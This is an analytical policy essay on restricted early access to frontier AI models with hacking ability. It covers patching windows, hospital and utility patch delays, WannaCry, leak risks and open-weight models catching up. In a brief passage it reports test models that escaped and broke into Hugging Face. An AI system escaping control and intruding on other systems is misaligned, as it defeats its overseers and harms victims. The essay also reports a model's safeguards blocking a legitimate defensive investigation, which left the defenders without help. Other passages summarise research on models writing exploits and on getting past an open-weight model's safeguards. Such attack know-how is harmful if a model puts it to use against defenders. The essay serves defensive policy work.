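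A delay also hurts ordinary users. Hayes and colleagues describe a business waiting for the next AI model because it corrects a known fault or security flaw in the current one. A 30-day hold leaves that business with the flaw for another month even though a fix already exists, and a small company may have to take engineers off other work to build a workaround. The delay mostly affects all businesses at once, so it doesn't change which of them is ahead unless a competitor is a trusted partner that gets the new model early.

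A patching window can therefore leave some flaws open while it helps to close others. The simplest remedy is for the developer to fix the current model separately, though some faults may need retraining that only the new version has had. A better one is to hold back only the new model's hacking ability, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Users then get most of the benefits on the first day, and the window can last longer with much less harm. But if attackers can get around the safeguards, the head start ends on the day of the public release.

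Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the threat was serious enough to justify a 90-day review despite its drawbacks. They also suggested that skipping review could slow the use of AI, because large companies and infrastructure operators may hesitate to adopt new models whose risks they can't judge. This is plausible, but it supports checking models before release more than any particular length of review.

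Landolt and colleagues note that a developer that weighs only its own costs may choose a window shorter than society needs. Commey points out that the window can also be too long, because restricted access protects subscription income and keeps customers dependent on the developer. A company might then keep a model restricted long after the security benefit has gone.

### A date or a milestone?

These disagreements make one standard length hard to justify. The Foundation for American Innovation says early access need not last equally long for every AI model or every agency, and continuous access may suit some better. An upgrade that adds little hacking ability needs a short window or none. In the game, the best window for the modest step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was 2 to 15 rounds in most draws, but in a fifth of draws it was best to have no window.

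Commey would tie the end of the window to results such as tested patches, protected systems and repaired open-source components. With a fixed date, a developer might release an AI model a week before the most important repair is finished, or keep waiting after the useful work is done. A developer could instead announce, for example, that it will wait until vendors have shipped patches for the 50 most dangerous flaws its model has found.

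The drawback is the one Arora and colleagues identified for single flaws. If the public release waits for the slowest vendor, that vendor has no deadline, and its delay holds up every other user. A vendor might even benefit from stalling if it had the new model and its competitors did not. Developers also have an incentive to announce milestones that are easy to meet. Setting a latest release date solves the first problem, and publishing the milestones in advance helps with the second.

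Under such a rule, the developer might set a limit of 24 weeks but release the model earlier if vendors finished the critical patches. If the pump manufacturer shipped its patch after ten weeks, the developer would still have to decide whether to wait for hospitals to install it. In the game, installation takes almost as long as all the manufacturer's work, so if the developer released the model as soon as the patch shipped, most of the wards would still be open to attack.

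## How fast can hospitals and utilities patch?

Hospitals and utilities seem to take weeks or months to fix a serious flaw, while attackers who use a newly published flaw often start within days. The measurements are rough, and nearly all come from companies that sell security products. They still suggest that a 30-day window would end before many operators had installed a patch, even if the vendor released it on the first day.

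### How long do repairs take?

The best-known figure comes from the annual data-breach report of Verizon, an American telecoms company. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the 2026 edition found that organisations took an average of 43 days to fix a critical flaw completely, up from 32 a year earlier, and that the typical organisation had about 50 per cent more of these flaws to fix. Qualys, which sells patching tools, supplied more than a billion anonymised repair records for the report (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). These records cover flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers have already used, which organisations ought to fix first.

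Verizon's average combines all industries. Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* ranks 14 industries, apparently from slowest to fastest, using tests of its clients' systems in 2025. Cobalt's *Healthcare Industry Takes 8 Months to Resolve Half of Serious Vulnerabilities* draws on penetration tests that Cobalt sells. For utilities, the security firm Check Point's *What the 2026 Exposure Gap Report Reveals About Remediation* gives a very short time to fix vulnerabilities, while an older study by Black Duck, a software-testing firm, gives a very long one, according to IT Pro's *Vulnerability management complexity is leaving enterprises at serious risk*.

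| Source | Sector | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edgescan | Medical | Average time from detecting a flaw to confirming its repair | 57 days |
| Edgescan | Banking | Same | 73 days |
| Edgescan | Energy and utilities | Same | 79 days |
| Cobalt | Healthcare | Time to fix half of the serious flaws that testers found | 8 months |
| Check Point | Utilities | Average time to resolve an "exposure" | 12.6 hours |
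| IT Pro, citing Black Duck | Utilities | Average time to close critical flaws at medium-sized sites | 876 days |

The two health figures differ partly because of how each firm counts. Suppose a hospital fixes 45 of its 100 flaws in an average of 57 days and never fixes the other 55. Edgescan's method would give 57 days because it averages only completed repairs, but the hospital would never reach the halfway point that Cobalt measures. Averages like Edgescan's therefore make slow organisations look faster than they are. Edgescan reports that large organisations leave open 37 per cent of the flaws found in a 12-month period.

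The figures for utilities are too far apart to average. Check Point's "exposures" may include problems that an operator can solve by changing a setting or blocking some traffic, which is much quicker than installing a patch. Neither figure is much help in estimating how long a water company takes to update a pump controller. Tenable, which sells scanning tools, studied repairs of a flaw that spies had exploited in Cisco network equipment, and found that energy and utilities were among the three slowest industries. This evidence covers only one flaw, but it supports Edgescan's ranking more than Check Point's.

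None of these figures isolates the time from a patch's release to its installation, which matters most for the end of a patching window. The companies also have a commercial reason to make delays look alarming. But their clients pay for help with security, so operators that can't afford it may well be slower.

### How fast do attackers move?

Between October 2024 and November 2025, 31 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's report began with an attacker exploiting a flaw, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. For the first time, this was a more common way in than stolen passwords.

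The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, according to the security firm Rapid7's 2026 *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. The mean, which a few late cases pull up, fell from 61 days to 28.5. CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence of an attack, so the attacks themselves begin earlier. Google's *M-Trends 2026*, which the Center for Internet Security cites, puts the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attackers began using flaws an average of a week before patches existed.

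An operator that takes 43 days to patch will not always be too late, because attackers ignore most flaws. Rapid7 found confirmed exploitation for only 0.8 per cent of the disclosures it tracked in 2025, up from below 0.1 per cent in 2022. EmberOT reports in *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) that only 29 of 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025 had a confirmed attack method in real use. But an operator can't know in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and attackers may use many more of them once AI makes exploits easier to write.

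Most of these figures describe 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A more recent test came in October 2026, when AI helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reports that someone published a working exploit and that security agencies told organisations to patch their systems or take them offline. The PHP project released its fixes on 21 October.

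Six days later, the scanning firm Censys found the fix on 23.6 per cent of affected services in the United States, 30.2 per cent in Britain, 31.6 per cent in Germany and 3.9 per cent in South Korea (서, *한국 PHP 보안패치율 세계 181위 '하위권'*, 2026). A separate scan by Bitsight put the American figure at 26.2 per cent (EconoTimes, *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S*, 2026). By then CISA had confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws (Jones, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, 2026). About three quarters of the American servers in each scan were therefore still exposed after the attacks had started.

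The scans don't separate hospitals or utilities from other owners, and they could miss patches that leave the visible version number unchanged. But a web server is usually easier to update than a turbine or a drug pump, so operators probably did no better with their physical equipment. Despite slow patching, South Korean officials had received no reports of break-ins through the PHP flaws by 27 October, though some victims may not have noticed.

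### Why are operators slow?

Much of the delay is outside an operator's control. To patch a medical pump, for example, a hospital has to wait for the manufacturer to write and validate the patch, then run its own tests, because a patch that works in the manufacturer's laboratory may conflict with other systems on the hospital's network.

Some vulnerabilities have no patch. Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of the firm's annual review of industrial security, found that 25 per cent of the advisories it examined in 2025 offered neither a patch nor any other remedy. A Dragos press release gives 26 per cent. Patches may also be unavailable for old software. When the PHP fixes came out, a scan of New Zealand websites found that a third were running versions too old for any official fix, according to News Wire's *PHP2Shell flaw, NCSC urges New Zealand websites to patch now* (2026). Their owners had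 to move to a newer version, which can break programs that depend on the old one.

Where a patch does exist, a plant may have to wait until it next stops for maintenance. If stops come every *T* days and the patch arrives at a random time between two of them, the average wait is *T*/2. The chance that a stop falls within the next *W* days is

*W*/*T*, as long as *W* is no longer than *T*.

A plant that stops once a year would therefore wait six months on average to patch, with an 8 per cent chance of a stop within 30 days. With a stop every three months, the chance rises to about a third. A plant with spare pumps can patch sooner by updating one while another runs. A plant that knows a model's release date in advance may be able to bring a stop forward.

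Industrial equipment is also harder to test than office computers. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that such equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could interrupt a service. A defender's own scan could do the same, so it is risky to point an AI model at a treatment plant while it is running. Many operators are also short of money and staff, and subsidised access to a model solves only part of that problem.

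Dragos judged that 3 per cent of the industrial flaws it assessed needed immediate action. It considered that 71 per cent could wait until the next maintenance stop or be handled with other protective measures, and that the rest were not worth fixing. But operators don't always pick out the urgent flaws. Edgescan's clients took an average of 134 days to fix serious flaws that a standard forecasting system gave a more than 70 per cent chance of being exploited, and Edgescan says organisations still go mainly by older severity scores. Dragos's judgement was also based on the attackers of 2025, and a flaw that could safely wait when few criminals knew how to use it may become urgent once a model can write the exploit.

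### WannaCry: a patch 59 days early

The WannaCry ransomware attack hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May 2017. It spread automatically from one computer to another through a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had released a patch for the versions of Windows it still supported on 14 March, 59 days earlier. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, which advised England's health service on computer security, told hospitals to install the patch, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public-spending watchdog.

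The WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 reported no infection, but some shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and others lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. The attack also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

WannaCry forced five hospitals to send ambulances elsewhere, and staff in some places went back to pen and paper. Officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, and Ghafur and colleagues later found no rise in deaths. The disruption could have been worse, but on the evening of the attack a security researcher activated a "kill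 switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices.

Old equipment accounts for only a small part of the damage. Most infected devices ran Windows 7, and the March patch would have protected them. About 5 per cent of NHS computers and equipment still used Windows XP, for which Microsoft issued a patch only after the attack. Some of these were MRI scanners and other machines that suppliers managed and hospitals could not update. The National Audit Office reports that suppliers often supported them poorly.

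The Department of Health had no formal way to check whether hospitals had followed the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it could not make them improve. Bad management in general does not seem to explain which trusts were infected, since the National Audit Office found no clear link between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership. Infected trusts tended to be larger. Some trusts told the auditors they struggled to combine computer systems after mergers and to run many versions of Windows at once.

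On the day of the attack, officials finally asked every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or taken other action. By Sunday evening, two days later, 44 per cent of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches, and more than half were still unprotected. Some of the patched practices may have installed them weeks before, so the figure does not show how much the emergency sped up patching.

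WannaCry is strong evidence that time alone is not enough. Hospitals had 56 days between the first alert and the attack, with a finished patch available throughout. Most would be in a much worse position during a 30-day pre-release window. WannaCry is weaker evidence that hospitals cannot patch in 56 days, because they had no deadline and nobody asked them to report their progress. The announced release date of a powerful model would give them a deadline, and a regulator could ask for progress reports.

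### Can AI plan an attack on a water system?

Attacking a power grid or a treatment plant has usually required some knowledge of how the equipment behaves, which most ransomware gangs lack. Research that the cybersecurity company Frenos published in October 2026 suggests that AI could supply some of that knowledge. According to Sabin, Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to a particular objective. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 required a complete attack plan.

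Three of the models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 per cent, and the best American one in 5.2 per cent.

Surprisingly, an open-weight model did better than three frontier ones. Some of the frontier models may have refused to help, but outsiders can't easily check because Frenos did not name any of the models. The tests covered only planning, and an attacker would still have to get into the network and cope with equipment that did not respond as expected. Frenos also has a commercial interest in the subject.

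The results may also understate the danger. Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas expects better tools would have helped them. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Mythos Preview eventually completed an attack on operational technology, which also suggests that models are getting better at such attacks. A utility that can install most patches only at its next maintenance stop should worry most about the 36 per cent, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model while the utility waits to patch.

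### What hurried patching can break

Patching faster can be dangerous too. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate failures interrupted Microsoft's email service, stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase and took down a classified network at the NSA. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack.

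The NSA's outage is the clearest case of a patch causing harm. *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026) reports that the agency said only that its network had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and that its most important work continued. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching the PHP flaws had caused some systems to "not come back up". *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* (CBS News) cites several unnamed sources who agreed.

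The next day the agency was still staggering employees' arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the recovering network (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, three days after the failure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

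This patch may not have been hurried. The PHP project had released its fixes 27 days before the network failed, and the NSA described the work as scheduled. The agency may have patched more exposed systems first. Even so, an organisation with the NSA's resources took almost four weeks and still lost a network for three days, so a small hospital has good reason to test patches carefully.

The evidence about the other outages is weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a Washington Sun report, based on three unnamed sources, that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed repairs of AI-found flaws were to blame. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug. Microsoft traced its failure to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused it.

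The growing number of patches makes such accidents more likely. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, Stanciuc reports. In the week of 12 October, the American government's vulnerability database added 5,461 flaws (Ward, 2026, *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*), nearly six times the weekly average for 2025. If a ward system fails after a hospital installs hundreds of changes together, the hospital can't easily tell which change to undo. Former security officials have given a similar warning (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

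How long a hospital should test a patch depends on which is the greater danger, an attack during testing or an outage caused by the patch. Suppose, with invented figures, that each day without the patch carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack costing $10 million, and that a week of testing cuts the chance of a $1 million outage from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Waiting a week adds 7 × 0.001 × $10 million, or $70,000, in expected damage from attacks. It saves 0.08 × $1 million, or $80,000, in expected damage from outages, so the hospital should test first. If AI doubles the daily chance of an attack, the expected damage from waiting rises to $140,000 and the hospital should install the patch at once. Early access lets operators test more safely because fewer attackers have the model before its release.

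### Thirty days without a patch

An operator with 30 days' notice and no patch can still make an attack less likely to succeed and easier to survive. According to the National Audit Office, every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected could have kept the malware out by managing its internet-facing firewalls, even without the patch.

Isolation comes first, because it protects equipment that may never get a patch. The rural hospital could set up its network so that only two computers in the pharmacy can send messages to the prescription program. The missing length check would still be there, but an attacker would have to take over one of those two computers to exploit it. Hospitals could have protected their Windows XP scanners the same way in 2017, though staff might then have had to carry results between departments by hand.

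A utility should also look at remote access, which lets engineers and suppliers control its equipment from elsewhere. A survey of more than 330 industrial security specialists by the SANS Institute (2025), an American training organisation, identified it as one of the main sources of risk. The devices that provide it are often so close to the production network that an intruder can easily move from the office network to the plant's, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*.

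The utility can remove remote connections that nobody uses and switch on the others only when a supplier has work to do. Closing all of them could delay patching, because the supplier may need one to install the patch and a small utility may have nobody on site who can do it.

Rehearsing manual operation takes staff time, but it can expose problems that are hard to see in a written plan. When a cyberattack hit the NHS in 2017, the NHS had a response plan but had never tested it locally. The first trusts reported trouble in the late morning, and officials did not settle who was in charge until 6:45 pm. Many hospitals could not receive emailed advice, so staff used WhatsApp on their own phones. To rehearse, a hospital could run one ward on paper for a shift, with nurses setting the pumps by hand, and a water company could have staff work its pumps and valves without the control system. Either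 might find that it has too few people to keep this up for more than a day or two.

That would be a serious gap, because recovery can be slow. In the SANS Institute's survey, almost one in five incidents took more than a month to fix. Edgescan recommends backups that the organisation has checked, which in practice means restoring one onto a spare machine and timing it. Keeping a copy disconnected from the network prevents ransomware from locking that copy too. A plant needs copies of its controllers' settings as well as its office files.

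Isolation can also cause the disruption it is meant to prevent. During WannaCry, more trusts were disrupted without being infected than were locked out by the ransomware, partly because some had received no advice and shut down systems in a hurry. A hospital with a month's notice can plan which systems to disconnect, in what order, and how each ward will manage without them.

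## Who is left out, and can the window be kept closed?

Early access to powerful models has gone first to large American companies, while most small operators have had to wait or got nothing. Patches to shared software help the organisations left out, but only if they install them quickly. Admitting more organisations would spread the benefit but make a leak more likely. The head start is short however few partners a developer chooses, because open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of the best closed models within about four to seven months.

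### Does a shared patch protect everyone?

All twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing were American. Most power, water and health organisations waited at least eight weeks longer than the partners for access. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies, and Mosk's study found that these companies' disclosures of flaws grew much more slowly than the partners' did. Open-source maintainers mostly received reports of flaws without the model that found them, and independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview.

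Hospitals outside the United States also depend on the American government for access. When the Commerce Department eased its export controls on Mythos 5 in June, American infrastructure organisations could use the model four days before anyone abroad. That delay did little harm, but a longer one could, because foreign hospitals face the same attackers with the same tools as American ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites a British government finding that in eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it.

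The usual reply is that many organizations use the same software. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the patch protects a clinic in Kenya as well as one in Kansas, even if neither has used the model. This is a good reason to start with the largest vendors, and it holds for anyone who installs updates automatically.

Partners' early access doesn't protect software that none of them makes or examines. A hospital's pharmacy program, for example, gets no safer when Apple patches its phones. A vendor's patch also can't correct mistakes in the hospital's own network, such as a server left open to the internet.

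Organizations that are slow to install patches have a worse problem, since a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry of the research group Epoch AI tested how cheaply an attacker could take advantage of this. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox fix before the finished update reaches users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the information available when each Firefox version came out and up to 48 hours to write an exploit.

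GLM-5.3 built a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each version took about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers had first spent heavily on a realistic test environment, and their Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw that nobody had published, which Mozilla has since patched. A similar effort against Google Chrome failed.

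Keeping source code private gives limited protection. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview worked from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose code Microsoft does not publish, and produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. A hospital that tests every patch for a month before installing it is therefore in more danger during that month than if nobody had found the flaw, and it faces this danger more often as the partners fix more flaws.

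Organisations without access can also be left without help during an attack. After OpenAI's escaped test models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai. It has plenty of AI engineers who could make that switch, but a hospital probably does not have them during a ransomware attack. A developer could reduce this problem by approving emergency access within hours.

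Organisations that aren't invited can use open-weight models as a partial substitute for early access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) suggests using them for particular jobs, such as sorting possible flaws, drafting patches and examining private code that a company can't send to an outside service. The pump manufacturer might have such code. But it would have to pay for computing and engineers, and a weaker model could cost more overall than an expensive one if it raises more false alarms.

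The patient in the rural hospital has a reasonable claim to protection. Protecting her requires someone to examine the software her hospital runs, and someone to help install the patch before attackers use it to find the flaw it fixes. The hospital doesn't need to use the restricted model itself. Giving early access only to large vendors gets widely used products examined but does very little to help hospitals install patches.

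### Do secret rules favour the largest developers?

The White House showed its August framework to a selected group of companies and has not published it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent. Developers that have seen the rules can build the review into their release schedules, while those that haven't may hold back a model unnecessarily, or release it and then find that officials expected to see it first.

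Officials could reply that the process applies only to the most advanced models. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it. Those companies would avoid both the delay and the briefing. This reply is fair for developers far behind the leaders but poor for those catching up, because the framework covers models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks without clearly defining either. Theresa Payton, who was chief information officer in the George W. Bush White House, said nobody really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box", according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

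Secrecy can also distort competition among the partners. A security firm that gets a model early can improve its products before its rivals can. A rival that doesn't know the selection criteria can't tell whether officials had a good reason to turn it down.

There are legitimate security reasons for keeping some of this private. Developers could train a model to stay just under a published threshold, and a list of every organisation with access to a restricted model would be useful to a thief. According to Mitchell, officials also defended the secrecy by saying the document was still changing. But agencies often publish drafts and revise them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the tests might need to be classified, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

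His distinction seems right. The government could publish the selection criteria, the application process and the number of partners in each sector while withholding the tests and the partners' names. A water utility would then know how to apply, and a small developer would know what to expect.

### Why are open-weight models exempt?

The framework covers only closed models, which people use through a service that the developer controls. It says that nothing in it restricts open-weight models after release, Axios reported. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

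Dahlkamp and colleagues describe an administration trying to reduce security risks without imposing rules so heavy that America would lose the technology race to China. They note that open-weight models did not yet match the best American products. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so treating them identically would create paperwork without giving equal protection.

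That argument is strong for models already released. Sites that host models can take them down, which stops many casual users, but they can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the developer of an open-weight model can't ensure that users adopt a later fix, whereas the host of a closed model can apply one for everyone.

The argument is much weaker before release, because the developer of an open-weight model still has the only copy and can delay as easily as anyone else. The delay also matters more, because the release can't be undone. Z.ai showed that such a delay is practical when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave selected security partners controlled access and offered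 to scan open-source projects for flaws. This created a small pre-release patching window, although two weeks is too short for most vendors to write and test a patch.

A government can sometimes warn operators without the developer's help. British and American testers released their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, four days before its Chinese developer, Moonshot, was due to publish the weights. An operator could have used those days to close remote connections, but would hardly have had time to install a backlog of patches.

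The better argument for the exemption is about competition. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the American framework relies on companies that want to stay on good terms with the government. "China doesn't care about that," a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If American developers of open-weight models, such as Nvidia, accepted a delay while Chinese developers did not, some customers would choose the Chinese product. Extending the framework to open-weight models would therefore protect operators only from the American ones, which are currently less worrying. It might still be worthwhile if an American company were about to release the most capable open-weight model.

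### How long before anyone can have the same model?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between when a frontier capability first appears and when it becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that society should use this time to prepare, because trying to restrict a dangerous capability indefinitely would fail and would require intrusive controls.

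Her reasoning depends on how the cost of training the best model differs from the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability. Training the best model gets more expensive each year, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it. But once one company has reached a given level, reaching it again quickly becomes cheaper. Someone attacking a hospital needs only a model good enough to break in, and such a model gets cheaper even as the best models improve.

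Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large garden. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes real nuclear controls as enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

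Several groups have estimated the length of the buffer for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, and its British counterpart, AISI, compared particular models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the most recent comparison, concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

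| Source | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

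The December comparison is less precise than it looks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. A difference of one success in ten could easily be luck. The tests also included no human defenders. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, so computing costs would deter few gangs.

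Mythos Preview's lead probably lasted between five and seven months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3's abilities were about as strong as Mythos Preview's. But they work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and Barry's index puts the model lower, at roughly the level of the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. If Fasano and colleagues are right, the lead ended around 28 August, when the two-week delay was due to finish. On a stricter view, it ended in November, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released.

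Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models. The weakness of these safeguards matters more than a small difference in ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview by the end of April, scoring 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert tasks to Mythos Preview's 68.6. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor its users and shut down their accounts.

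The buffer was also very uneven. Counting to 28 August, the large technology companies had 143 days from Glasswing's public launch, plus the weeks in which they had already been using the model. The power, water and health organisations that joined on 2 June had at most 87 days. OpenAI's $1 billion offer to small operators came six days after the weights were due, and Anthropic's programme with makers of industrial equipment came almost six weeks after that date. The organisations that need the most time to patch therefore got the least, and many of them received help only after the buffer had ended.

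Some writers doubt that the head start mattered. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already closed much of the gap. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert went further, writing that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. His evidence was that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, little had visibly changed.

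After the PHP flaws and a series of other serious disclosures, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but was "nervous about it". He thought that "fine" might undersell the turbulence ahead. He also noted that an exploit like the one Epoch AI built for Firefox is only one step in an attack, since the attacker still has to get a victim to the malicious web page. His original evidence, a quiet September, can't show what would have happened if attackers had got such a model in April, because the largest vendors had been searching and patching their products for about five months by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. The quiet is equally consistent with the window having worked.

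Another objection is that restricting a model delays the wrong people. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports tests in which a system that used no restricted frontier model scored nine out of nine with expert-built supporting software and zero out of nine without it. The paper argues that states and organised criminals can build such software, and that others can copy it once somebody publishes it. This limits what a window can do against a foreign intelligence service. But small gangs also attack hospitals, and delaying them for a few months is useful.

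Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a capability, as developers do when they hold back a model. The other is to recognise earlier that the capability is coming, which takes nothing away from users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already forecast that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra recently completed AISI's hardest simulated network, which Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to complete. A utility can therefore expect attackers to have that level of skill within months, and can start preparing without access to either OpenAI model.

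### More partners, more leaks

Restricted access can fail in several ways. Someone could steal the model's weights, and the developer could not undo that. An outsider could use a partner's login, or a partner's own staff could misuse the model. Partners normally use a closed model over the internet and never hold the weights, so the developer can detect suspicious use and close the account. There have already been reports of unauthorised access to restricted models, and Kaminsky's DNS flaw leaked from a single firm that he had briefed.

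Suppose that each partner has a 0.5 per cent chance of letting an attacker use the model at some point during a 90-day window. The figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that leaks at different partners are independent. With *n* partners, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*.

If a leak is equally likely on any day, we can also calculate how long defenders have the model to themselves on average.

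| Number of partners | Chance of at least one leak | Average time before a leak or the end of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 80 days |
| 200 | 63% | 57 days |

To bring the risk with 200 partners back to 22 per cent, each partner would have to be about four times as careful. Small operators are likely to be less careful than Microsoft, because they have fewer people watching their accounts.

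The larger group may still be the better choice. Fifty partners with 80 days each have a total of 4,000 organisation-days of exclusive use, while 200 partners with 57 days each have 11,400. At least in this range, the number of partners grows faster than the exclusive period shrinks. But the added partners must be able to use the time well. If the first 50 include the vendors whose patches protect nearly everyone, adding 150 hospitals that lack the staff to run the model mostly adds risk.

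Admitting partners in stages reduces the conflict. If 50 vendors have the model for the first 60 days and 150 operators join them for the last 30, the chance of a leak falls from 63 to 39 per cent. Operators get access once there are fixes to install, as under Japan's rule for ordinary flaws, and can use the model to check their own networks. Having one security firm run the model for many hospitals also reduces the number of accounts, but a break-in at that firm could expose all its customers' flaws at once.

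A leak also does less damage if the developer notices it quickly. An attacker with a stolen login might find a few flaws in an afternoon but hundreds in two months. The White House framework applies similar precautions to the government's own copy. Axios reported that few employees would have access, and that officials would keep models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Similar rules would be sensible for partners too, but each added requirement makes it harder for a small utility to take part.

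### What could notice do about dangers without a patch?

The US order's early-access process covers only hacking, because its classified tests measure "advanced cyber capabilities", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

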